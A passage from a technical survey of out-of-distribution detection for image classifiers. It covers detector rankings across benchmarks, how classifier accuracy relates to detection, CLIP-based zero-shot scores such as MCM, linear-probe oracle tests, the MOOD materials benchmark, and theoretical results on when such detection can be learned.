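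Zhang and colleagues regard this as a defect, since a person would still recognise a blurred dog as a dog. But the classifier is right on only 54% of the ID images in this setting, so a detector that rejects many of them may be preventing errors. The AUROC doesn't distinguish a blurred dog the classifier labelled correctly from one it labelled "cat". A developer who cares about wrong labels should count them separately before choosing a detector by its full-spectrum score.

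### How often a detector has to win

Two years before OpenOOD v1.5, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, asked whether any of three popular detectors consistently beat the others. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and combined these with seven outlier datasets into 16 pairs without shared classes. No outliers were available for tuning. They then repeated everything with a tenth of the training data. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 16, on which the first detector had the higher AUROC:

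| Comparison | All training data | A tenth of the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODIN against MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis distance against MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance against ODIN | 12 | 3 |

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that no detector is inherently better, because none won all 16 comparisons against another, which is a strict standard. If two detectors were equally good and the 16 pairs were independent, a given one of them would win 14 or more only about 0.2% of the time. The pairs share three training sets, so they are not independent, but ODIN's advantage over MSP in these tests was not just chance. Win counts also ignore margins. A detector that wins 14 times by half a point and loses twice by 30 points would be a poor choice for many systems.

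The change with less training data is harder to dismiss. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with all the data, but lost to it on 13 with less. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. With 512 features it has over 131,000 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. They propose a simpler measure, the average squared distance to a sample of images from each class, which needs no covariance matrix. It beat Mahalanobis distance on 10 pairs with little data, but on only 4 with all the data.

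They also constructed two small datasets in the plane to show that the reversals don't come from implementation details. In one, the outliers lie far from the ID examples and far from the boundary between the classes, so a linear classifier is very confident about them. MSP has an AUROC of 0%, and the distance to the nearest training example has an AUROC of 100%. In the other, the outliers lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray ID examples. There, MSP reaches 100% and the distance 32.5%. The models behind both scores label every ID test example correctly in both datasets. Neither detector is better in general, and averaging over such datasets would not show which one suits a new application.

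Neither ODIN nor the Mahalanobis detector was consistently better, even when both were tuned on outliers. With this tuning, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 11 pairs with all the training data and on 6 with a tenth of it.

Detector rankings on photographs are even weaker evidence for medical data, as MSP's failure on Bomatter and Gouk's altered EEG recordings suggests. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) is a separate benchmark for medical images. Its FPR@95 values range from below 10% to above 95%, so the choice of detector and outliers matters at least as much there as for photographs. A hospital has more reason to trust a comparison of detectors on scans like its own than their ranking on ImageNet.

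### Whether a more accurate classifier detects better

The evidence seems contradictory on whether training a more accurate classifier also improves outlier detection. Shafaei and colleagues found that MSP and ODIN detected outliers better with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, which is generally more accurate. However, in *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy and detection rise together.

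#### The evidence for a correlation

Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on some of a dataset's classes and used the rest as outliers. For CIFAR-10, they trained on six classes and held out four. Across several datasets and three training methods, the correlation between accuracy on the training classes and AUROC for detecting the held-out classes was 0.95.

Much of this correlation could reflect differences between the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from other digits, whereas Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. Such differences would produce a correlation even if improving the classifier on any one dataset did not improve detection.

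Their other experiments avoid this problem. For networks trained on ImageNet and tested on held-out ImageNet-21K classes, the correlation across various architectures was 0.88 for the hard outliers and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both. They then improved a single network on Tiny ImageNet with longer training, stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images) and other standard techniques, and AUROC rose along with accuracy. With these improvements, a threshold on the largest logit matched or beat the best specialised methods on most of the standard benchmarks.

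Their theoretical explanation is less convincing, because calibration concerns only inputs from the known classes. A classifier trained with cross-entropy on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated, so they expect more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated, and low confidence to be a better sign of an unseen class. However, the exact posterior in the earlier example of two classes on a line is perfectly calibrated and still gives one class a probability close to 1 far from the data.

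#### Fifty-six versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, which keeps the architecture and training data the same. The recipes include data augmentation, initial training without labels, and training on adversarial examples. The paper averages the results of 21 post-hoc detectors over eight outlier sets, including the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5, two sets of small greyscale images, and the synthetic unit tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Although the problem statement rules out using OOD samples for calibration, the experiments tuned the detectors that have parameters on a validation set that contained outliers.

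AUROC rose with accuracy up to the 76.2% of the standard recipe and then fell slightly. The rank correlation was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. Both parts of this pattern need some caution:

- Most of the less accurate networks had trained on adversarial examples, which lowers accuracy and also brings the logits closer together. The rise may therefore be an effect of adversarial training and not of accuracy.
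- A correlation of −0.08 is very weak. The reported significance presumably counts every combination of network, detector and outlier set as a separate observation, and with only 56 networks such a value could easily be chance. The results show that extra accuracy stopped helping on average, but they are poor evidence that it does harm.

Above the standard accuracy, the performance of SCALE and ReAct declined markedly, while that of GEN, a score computed from the class probabilities, hardly declined. SCALE and ReAct rely on a particular pattern of activations. Recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which train on blends of two images, change that pattern by compressing the features and narrowing the range of the largest logits.

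In an analysis of variance, the category of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of network and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than the network alone or the detector alone. Without the near-OOD sets, on which all detectors struggle, the combination's share rose to 33%.

#### What could reconcile the results

Part of the correlation is a matter of arithmetic. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on the ID test images, $A_{\text{right}}$ the AUROC for separating the outliers from the ID images it labels correctly, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the AUROC for separating them from the ones it gets wrong. Then

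$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}.$$

*One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that MSP separates outliers from correctly classified in-distribution images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 67.7%, since MSP tends to be low on images that the classifier gets wrong. If accuracy rises from 76% to 81% and both values stay the same, the overall AUROC rises from 85.2% to 86.3%, even though the network handles the outliers exactly as before. For the nearest-neighbour score, with values of 89.1% and 84.0%, the same improvement in accuracy adds only a quarter of a point. For GRAM, which looks for unusual correlations between activations at several layers, the two values are almost equal, so accuracy has almost no effect.

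Accuracy is therefore most likely to correlate with detection performance for scores that also predict the classifier's mistakes, such as MSP. Vaze and colleagues used MSP and the largest logit, while the 2026 comparison averages over many scores that behave differently.

The way in which a network gains accuracy matters too. Zhang and colleagues tested several forms of augmentation, and two of their results make a useful contrast:

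| Change to the training | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC of MSP | Near-OOD AUROC of ASH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AugMix, ImageNet-1K | 76.2% → 77.6% | 76.0% → 77.5% | 78.2% → 82.2% |
| RegMixup, ImageNet-200 | 86.4% → 87.3% | 83.3% → 84.1% | 82.4% → 79.4% |

Both recipes improved accuracy and MSP. One raised ASH by four points to 82.2%, the best near-OOD result of any method in the ImageNet-1K comparison, while the other lowered it by three. Changing the architecture can also help some detectors and hurt others. Two vision transformers were about five points more accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K but had no clear advantage in detection. ASH and ReAct did much worse on them, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did better.

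The result of Shafaei and colleagues fits this account. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ in much more than accuracy, and two architectures are too few to isolate the effect of accuracy. The result does show that the more accurate of two networks does not always detect better, and none of the later results contradicts this.

#### Choosing for a particular network

For networks trained in the standard way, *One Model, Many Behaviors* recommends the detectors that lead established benchmarks. For heavily regularised networks, it recommends detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, the relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied a lot. GRAM was second at 6.54 and varied less.

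GRAM's high rank illustrates why the choice of test images matters. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, GRAM scored only 61.7% on near-OOD and 79.7% on far-OOD images, well below MSP. The later comparison adds greyscale and synthetic images, which make up two of its four outlier categories. Early-layer statistics may well be good at detecting these images, though differences between the two implementations may also contribute to GRAM's higher rank. A developer whose system will never receive such images should exclude them before ranking detectors.

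A developer can train the network for accuracy first, then choose a detector by comparing a handful on that network, and repeat the comparison whenever the training recipe changes. Training the network from several random starting points shows whether one detector's lead over another is larger than the variation between runs. The comparison takes little compute relative to training, since post-hoc detectors can reuse the stored features and logits.

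### Comparing an image with class names

Pretraining on large image collections made some older tests look much easier. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers for the task in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The Mahalanobis distance's high AUROC in Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test also came from using such a network.

CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, made it possible to do without training on the ID classes altogether. It has one network for images and one for text, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions so that an image and its caption get similar feature vectors. Fort and colleagues also used CLIP as a detector, but they gave it the names of candidate outlier classes. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, removed that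 requirement. Their score, maximum concept matching (MCM), needs only the names of the known classes:

1. For each class $k$, write a text such as "this is a photo of a cat" and compute its feature vector.
2. Compute the feature vector of the image, and take its cosine similarity $c_k(x)$ with each text vector.
3. Apply softmax with temperature $\tau$ and keep the largest value:

$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{c_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j(x)/\tau}}.$$

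Ming and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1 unless they state otherwise. Suppose a photograph of a cat has similarities of 0.30 with the text for cat and 0.20 with the text for dog, and a photograph of an airplane has similarities of 0.16 and 0.15 with the same texts. MCM is 0.525 for the cat and 0.502 for the airplane. Both scores are close to 0.5 because the cosines differ so little, but only the order of the scores matters.

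Softmax helps here, although removing it often helps with ordinary classifiers. Ming and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Cross-entropy pushes the correct logit far above the others, whereas CLIP's similarities stay close together. They observe that an outlier tends to be about equally similar to all the class texts, while an ID image is clearly more similar to one than to the rest. Assuming roughly this pattern, they prove that thresholding the softmax score at a high enough temperature accepts no more outliers than thresholding the largest similarity.

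With one pretrained model and no further training, MCM reached an average AUROC of 99.9% on a dataset of car models, 99.4% on Food-101, 94.5% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and 91.5% on all of ImageNet. The outliers were plants, scenes and textures, which are easy to distinguish from cars, so the first two figures are less impressive than they look. A harder test used two small subsets of ImageNet with related classes, such as dogs as ID and wolves as outliers. There MCM beat a baseline that used only image features by 13.1 points.

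Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with an ordinary classifier that had the same vision transformer architecture and was trained on ImageNet-1K. CLIP was substantially better on far-OOD images, but the comparison was inconclusive on near-OOD images. They also tested DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, by training a single linear layer on its features. The resulting classifier beat the ordinary one in every comparison, including the full-spectrum ones.

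### Why zero-shot rankings change

This kind of detection is called zero-shot because the model needs no training images of the known classes. Moving to a new task only requires writing new class names, so a developer might also reuse the detector that performed best on ImageNet. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested whether this works, using 17 ID datasets, seven detectors and three models (CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core).

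Their cleanest results come from five OpenOOD tests with CLIP. Two of the detectors need a brief introduction. GL-MCM adds a comparison of separate parts of the image to MCM, and NegLabel adds thousands of words from WordNet as examples of what the image might show instead. The table gives FPR@95, so lower is better:

| ID data | Largest similarity | Energy score | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis distance | NegLabel |
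| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K | 72.7% | 97.0% | 60.0% | 53.1% | 96.6% | 46.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | 45.7% | 95.6% | 32.2% | 28.7% | 86.9% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.5% | 68.8% | 19.4% | 16.4% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.5% | 77.9% | 82.4% | 67.8% | 37.7% | 88.7% |
| MNIST | 23.5% | 34.4% | 30.8% | 31.2% | 0.2% | 69.0% |

NegLabel is the best of the six on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The Mahalanobis distance is nearly the reverse.

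The choice of outliers also affects these results. On the older ImageNet test of plants, scenes and textures, the same implementation of MCM had an FPR@95 of 42.7%, compared with 60.0% on the OpenOOD sets. De la Jara and colleagues found a photograph of an igloo in the older test that also appears, with slightly different compression, in ImageNet's validation set.

#### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by two properties of the similarities. The *level* is the largest similarity, and the *sharpness* is how far the largest similarity exceeds the average. MCM measures only sharpness. Because the similarities differ by much less than 1, a temperature of 1 is already high, so MCM behaves like ODIN's softmax at a temperature of 1,000.

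Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.12 with the text for cat and 0.22 with the text for dog. Its MCM score is 0.525, the same as for a photograph of a cat with similarities of 0.30 and 0.20. The largest similarity does distinguish the two photographs, since it is 0.22 for the fox and 0.30 for the cat.

With satellite images as ID data, even the ID images match no class text sharply, and MCM had an FPR@95 of 98%, worse than guessing. With 200 bird species as ID data, MCM accepted 23% of the outliers, while using the largest similarity as the score accepted only 2%. The theorem of Ming and colleagues assumes that outliers match all class texts about equally, which is evidently little help on datasets where the level of similarity is what separates ID images from outliers.

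The energy score works well for ordinary classifiers, where the largest logits dominate the sum of exponentials. With cosine similarities, every class contributes almost equally, so the same formula gives roughly the average similarity to all the class texts plus a constant. On ImageNet-1K, the score's AUROC was 42.7%, below chance.

Temperature has a large effect too. In these experiments, MSP uses the same softmax as MCM but at CLIP's original scale, which corresponds to a much lower temperature. On the birds, MSP accepted 77% of the outliers and MCM accepted 23%. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) adopts MCM because it needs no retraining or complex tuning, but also notes that the right temperature depends on the dataset. If so, a developer has to choose the temperature without knowing the outliers.

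NegLabel depends on its word list. The words it selected for CIFAR-100 and MNIST overlapped by about 90% with those it selected for ImageNet. WordNet has many names for things that might appear among photographs of everyday objects, but far fewer that help distinguish a digit from other small greyscale images.

#### How far this audit reaches

The main claim of De la Jara and colleagues is that every detector exceeds an FPR@95 of 80% on at least one ID dataset. For two detectors, largest similarity and GL-MCM, this claim rests on looser tests than the five in the table. These tests use the same ImageNet-based outliers for every ID dataset, including any classes that also appear in the ID data. If the ID images are paintings of animals, for instance, some outliers may be photographs of the same animals. De la Jara and colleagues describe these as stress tests, not strict tests of unseen classes.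 The reversals in the table don't depend on these looser tests.

Changing only the model can also change which detector works best. In 7 of 13 groups of ID data, the best of five detectors was not the same for CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. The best detector usually had a clear lead, so near-ties don't explain these differences.

Their remedy is to accept an image only if the original detector's score, the level and the sharpness all look normal for ID data. On the five tests with CLIP, this lowered the average FPR@95 of MCM from 42.6% to 30.5%, and detectors that had differed by 30 points ended up within about 3 points of each other. But they had developed the rule on smaller versions of the same five tests. The remedy did not fully transfer to the two other models either. The average for MCM improved by 14.3 and 8.6 points, but 5 of the 10 individual results got worse.

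Better rejection also does not make a zero-shot classifier accurate. CLIP labelled only 38% of the MNIST digits correctly in these experiments, so even with a detector that accepted every digit and rejected everything else, 62% of the accepted images would be mislabelled.

### What "unseen" means after pretraining

Ming and colleagues define "out of distribution" by the labels of the task, not by the pretraining data. If the known classes are cat and dog, an airplane is out of distribution for CLIP, even though CLIP was almost certainly pretrained on images of airplanes. This is the sensible definition for a system that has to withhold wrong labels, but it makes the test easier than one with an object absent from the pretraining data. The network already has features for airplanes and only has to detect that "cat" and "dog" describe them badly.

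Networks pretrained on a larger set of labels and then fine-tuned have the same problem. In Vaze and colleagues' experiments, a vision transformer did not follow the general relation between accuracy and detection. They point out that it had the benefit of pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which contains the classes used as unseen classes in the test. *One Model, Many Behaviors* avoids this problem by using only networks trained on ImageNet itself.

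DINOv2 may get good results because its features are better in general, or because its pretraining images included many of the outlier classes. Comparing it with an ImageNet classifier can't separate these explanations.

Whether the overlap makes a result too optimistic depends on the application. The selfies and screenshots that a food classifier receives are common on the web, so a benchmark whose outliers were in the pretraining data is a reasonably realistic test for it. The same benchmark is a much worse guide for a system that must detect a newly described species or a kind of defect that nobody has photographed.

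When the pretraining data have labels, as in ImageNet-21K, one can check for the effect directly by comparing outlier classes that the pretraining included with those it did not, after matching the two groups for their resemblance to the known classes. This is much harder for web-scale collections. A search of the captions for "tayra" would miss every photograph of a tayra whose caption calls it a weasel. Retraining without the class would settle the question, as it did for Balachandran's memos, but few people have the compute to retrain a model on hundreds of millions of images. An easier option is to collect outliers that did not exist when the pretraining data were gathered, such as new products, though these may still look much like older ones.

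Even extensive pretraining leaves some outliers hard to detect, as the high error rates on Fi-ImageNet-1k showed.

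## Telling whether the score or the features are at fault

A detector can do badly on a set of outliers for two reasons. The network may give the outliers the same features as in-distribution (ID) images. No score computed from those features can then separate them, so a different network is needed. Alternatively, the features may differ in a way that the score doesn't measure, which calls for a different score.

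### The oracle test

One way to find out which problem a detector has is to train a classifier on the features of ID images and outliers together:

1. Run both sets of images through the network and store their features.
2. Use half of the features to train a linear classifier, known as a probe, to tell outliers from ID images.
3. Compute the probe's AUROC on the other half and compare it with the detector's AUROC on the same images.

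A linear probe computes a learned weighted sum of the features. It needs labelled outliers for training, so it can't replace the detector, and researchers often call it an oracle. Suppose the detector has an AUROC of 0.60. If the probe reaches 0.98, the features contain a strong signal that the score misses. If the probe reaches only 0.62, the features contain little that a weighted sum can pick up, so trying more scores on them is less promising.

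Both good and bad probe results can mislead. A probe can do well by recognising which collection an image came from, so it is better to take the ID images and the outliers from the same source. The linear rule that Lee and Kang fitted to all features was such a probe, and it did much worse on outlier datasets it had not trained on. A probe can also do badly because it had too few examples. With 2,048 features and 500 images, it can usually separate the training images perfectly by chance and still fail on new ones.

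### How a distance misses a signal that a probe finds

Suppose the features of ID images are 512 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outliers differ only in the first number, which has a mean of 3. A linear probe learns to use that number alone. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squares of all 512, so its average rises only from 512 for ID images to 521 for outliers, while its standard deviation among ID images is 32.

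| Reader of the features | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis distance, first number only | 0.97 |
| Mahalanobis distance, 32 numbers including the first | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all 512 numbers | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance, any selection without the first number | 0.50 |

The features are the same in every row. Someone who knew that the outliers differ in the first number could raise the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.97 by dropping the others, but no one could identify that number from the ID data alone.

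Balachandran proves a general version of this. If the outliers have the same covariance as the ID data and differ only in their mean, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of the shift relative to the ID spread, not on its direction. A score fitted to ID data alone cannot be used to identify the direction that separates the outliers.

In 19 tests without the trained-class leak, Balachandran's probes had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. The gap between the probe and the best detector was 0.001 for a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the outliers, and 0.29 for a text classifier with an unseen newsgroup about Mac hardware. But a fair oracle test gives the probe and the detector the same inputs, and here the probes used a summary of how the features changed when parts of the network were switched off, while some of the detectors used the ordinary features. In one test, the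 Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary features had a higher AUROC than the probe, 0.940 against 0.918.

In an earlier version of the paper, Balachandran reported that the gap grows as outliers get closer to the ID data, with a correlation of −0.79. Balachandran retracts this because the measure of closeness was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035.

### The features of ImageNet networks

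Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, with an AUROC of 0.537. The network had learned its task well, labelling 95% of its own test images correctly. They blame the poor detection on overlapping features. Their evidence is a plot of the features' first two principal components, the two directions along which the features vary most. The example above shows that outliers can be easy to separate along one direction even when the distance over all features is almost useless. A probe trained on cats and dogs would be a stronger test of whether this network's features distinguish them.

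Li and colleagues trained probes on four ImageNet networks (two ResNets and two vision transformers), with outliers from ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist. On the harder outlier sets, even the probes could not cleanly separate outliers from in-distribution images, which suggests that part of the problem lies in the features.

They then measured how much a better choice of directions would improve the Mahalanobis distance. They computed principal components from ID images and outliers together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the distance and the probe.

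The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to give a similar improvement using only ID data. On ImageNet-OOD, they did better than the plain Mahalanobis distance for the ResNets, but about the same or worse for the vision transformers.

The directions that helped with one outlier set did not help with the others. For one vision transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it significantly worse on textures and iNaturalist. The same thing happens in the 512-number example if a developer keeps only the first number and the next outliers differ in the second. Developers can therefore get the 10-point gain in a deployed detector only if they have examples of the outliers it will receive.

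#### Larger networks

Larger networks and more pretraining reduced the errors, but slowly. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12 networks. The largest, a DINOv2 vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, still had a probe error (1 minus the AUROC) of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six detectors did worse than the probe on every network, and using outliers to help choose the directions again closed much of the gap.

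In a wider comparison of 54 networks using the maximum softmax probability (MSP), AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose almost linearly with classification accuracy up to about 75%, and varied much more above that. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUROC than others of similar accuracy, but their pretraining data included the classes in ImageNet-OOD.

### Whether the remaining error is irreducible

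Li and colleagues call the probe's error irreducible and say that no feature-based method can avoid it. This is too strong, because a linear probe is only one way of reading the features. The best possible score is the ratio of the two feature densities,

$$\frac{f_{\text{ID}}(h)}{f_{\text{OOD}}(h)},$$

and its AUROC is at least as high as that of any other score computed from $h$. The probe's true AUROC may be well below this maximum. Its error is thus an upper limit on the unavoidable error, whereas the claim needs a lower limit.

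A detector fitted without any outliers can even beat the oracle. Suppose the only feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 within each group, and the means are −3 and 3 for two equally common ID classes and 0 for the outliers. A linear probe can only rank inputs by increasing or decreasing feature value, and its AUROC is 0.5 either way. Scoring inputs by their distance to the nearest class mean gives an AUROC of about 0.93.

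Real features can have a similar arrangement. Pearce and colleagues describe classes that form clusters spread around the origin, with unfamiliar images tending to lie closer to it. A linear probe would have trouble separating these images from familiar ones. It would have less trouble if the network's features were never negative, because their sum would then roughly measure the length of the feature vector.

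The probe also uses only the last layer before the logits. An earlier layer may have represented a difference between two kinds of image that later layers discarded because it was irrelevant to the training task. The pixels contain the information needed to tell a dog from a cat, since people can do it by looking.

Errors in the test set may account for a small part of the 5%. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that at least 655 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images (1.3%) show none of its classes. If a perfect detector scored these images like other outliers, it would lose about 0.65 points of AUROC.

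Training a small neural network as a second probe, and repeating the test on several layers, would show whether the error comes from the features or the linear probe. Some of the error may well remain, because the training task doesn't require features that distinguish every unseen class. Until someone runs these tests, the 5% figure describes only one probe. The more important finding is that the detectors do much worse than even this probe, which is true whether or not the probe's error can be reduced.

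### Two kinds of failure in materials prediction

The benchmark *MOOD* uses probes to sort failures into two kinds. Its networks predict a material's properties, such as refractive index, from its crystal structure. Each rule divides the materials into two groups, such as oxides and everything else, and the smaller group becomes the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. Four architectures, five properties and 15 rules gave 264 usable combinations.

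For each property, *MOOD* compares 15 detectors with a linear probe and a small neural network trained on the same features. A property has a method bottleneck if the linear probe's average AUROC is at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above the average detector's. It has an encoder bottleneck if the probe's average is below 0.55. All other properties count as mixed.

| Predicted property | Linear probe | Average detector | Best single detector | Bottleneck |
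| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | Method |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | Method |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | Encoder |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | Encoder |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | Encoder |

The first label depends on what the probe is compared with. The probe beats the best single detector by only 0.03 for the refractive index and 0.04 for the shear modulus, and *MOOD* acknowledges that both properties would be labeled mixed under that comparison. That comparison is more relevant because a developer would presumably use the best detector available.

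The averages also hide large differences between combinations. To test whether a probe's result could be due to chance, *MOOD* shuffles the ID and OOD labels 100 times and retrains the probe each time. The real labels gave a significantly better result at the 1% level in 16 of 56 combinations for the refractive index and 16 of 60 for the shear modulus. In the strongest cases, the probe's AUROC was close to 1. In most of the others, the probe found no clear signal either, even though the property as a whole has a "method bottleneck". Diagnosing each network and kind of outlier separately is more informative.

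The evidence for the encoder bottleneck is better in one respect than the evidence from ImageNet, because it includes a nonlinear probe, a small neural network. Its results differed from the linear probe's by only 0.023 on average and never exceeded 0.629 on the last three properties, so the linear probe probably did not miss a strong but simple nonlinear signal. But both probes use features from the same layer, and *MOOD* says that they do not bound all the information in those features.

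The proposed explanation is that a network keeps only the information that helps it predict its target. The refractive index depends heavily on a material's composition, so preserving composition helps the network predict it, while the bulk modulus may be predictable from coarser quantities such as density and average bond stiffness. The probes stayed near chance on the last three properties even when the ID and OOD materials had substantially different compositions, so the inputs differed in a way that the probes could not detect in the features.

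This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The shear modulus and the bulk modulus both measure stiffness, yet they fall into different groups. It is also surprising that networks whose input includes the chemical elements retain no readable trace of them. A result so close to 0.5 may come from a simple mistake, such as storing features and labels in different orders, rather than from the encoder. Probing the same features for something the network must represent, such as the property it predicts, would catch this.

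### When detection without outliers is possible

A probe learns from labelled outliers, and a detector normally has to work without them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their conference paper of 2022, ask when this is possible in principle. They consider a set $\mathcal{D}$ of possible situations, each of which combines an ID distribution with an outlier distribution. Detection is *learnable* for a class of rules $\mathcal{H}$ if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

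$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n) \quad \text{for every } D \in \mathcal{D}.$$

Here $S$ is a training set of $n$ ID examples, $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss of rule $h$ in situation $D$, and $\varepsilon(n)$ must shrink to zero as $n$ grows. Given enough ID data, the algorithm must perform nearly as well as the best available rule, whichever of the possible outliers appear. A second definition uses AUROC instead of the loss.

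#### Two outlier distributions that require opposite rankings

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a network maps every cat to one feature vector and every dog to another, and half of the ID images are cats. Foxes get exactly the features of dogs, and lynxes get exactly the features of cats. In one situation all the outliers are foxes, and in the other all are lynxes. A detector can only decide which of the two feature vectors gets the higher score:

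| Detector | AUROC if the outliers are foxes | AUROC if the outliers are lynxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores cat features higher | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Scores dog features higher | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Scores both equally | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The detector that works best on foxes works worst on lynxes. The training photographs show only cats and dogs and are the same whether foxes or lynxes appear later, so no algorithm can learn from them which detector to choose, however many it receives.

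Fang and colleagues turn this into a general test. If detection is learnable under AUROC, the best AUROC on a mixture of two outlier distributions must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs on each. With equal numbers of foxes and lynxes, the best AUROC is 0.50, because the outliers have the same features as the ID images. The best AUROCs on foxes alone and lynxes alone average 0.75, so the condition fails.

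Detection is therefore not learnable if every pair of distributions is possible. This result requires only that the class of scores contain two scores that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, as any useful class does.

#### Without overlap

The foxes and dogs had identical features, so one might hope that detection becomes learnable once ID inputs and outliers never coincide. Fang and colleagues prove that this is not enough if the class of rules meets three conditions:

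- For every possible input, the class contains a rule that rejects it.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can divide into accepted and rejected ones in every possible way.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule in the class can accept.

Ordinary neural networks generally meet all three conditions when their inputs are continuous. In standard supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible, so OOD detection is harder in this sense.

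Suppose, for example, that a million random serial numbers are ID and a different million are OOD. Nearly every test number will be new to a learner that has seen 1,000 ID numbers, and nothing about the number will indicate which group it belongs to. A larger sample would help, but the same problem would return if each group had a billion numbers.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen this result and then look for ways around it. They show that detection is still impossible in general even if the number of training examples can depend on the situation, as long as the algorithm eventually stops, and the class of rules is unrestricted. If outliers make up a share $\alpha$ of the inputs, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every situation without overlap. This bound is 25% when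 half of the inputs are outliers. Their proof also refutes Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable whenever a class that works for supervised learning contains a perfect rule.

Additional assumptions make detection possible:

| What is known, besides that ID inputs and outliers never coincide | Learnable if the number of examples may depend on the situation | Learnable with a fixed number of examples |
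| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | If the size of the ID region has a known limit |
| The ID density or the OOD density has a known degree of smoothness | Yes | If the size of the ID region has a known limit |
| The ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The ID region is convex and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No |

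The second row covers far-OOD inputs. Its algorithm accepts an input that lies within $\tau$ of some training example. It never accepts an outlier, since all outliers are further than $\tau$ from the training examples, and it accepts more of the ID inputs as the training set grows. The third row allows outliers to be arbitrarily close to ID inputs, provided that either the ID density or the OOD density cannot change too abruptly. If the OOD density cannot, few outliers can lie right next to an ID example.

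These guarantees may need an impractical amount of data. Suppose the ID region is a cube in 20 dimensions, five times as wide as the balls of radius $\tau$ around the training examples. Covering it takes at least $5^{20}$ examples, or about 95 trillion. The assumptions also have to hold in the space where the detector works. Dogs and cats differ in their pixels, but if a network gives them the same features, a feature-based detector can't tell them apart.

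Fang and colleagues also give an exact condition for the case that matters most when the training set is fixed. If there are only finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss on ID inputs and on every outlier distribution under consideration. The condition fails if the possible outliers include foxes, lynxes, or both, because each has the features of a known class, and any rule that rejects it also rejects known animals. The condition would hold if the only possible outliers were airplanes with features of their own.

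### Two conclusions from the same evidence

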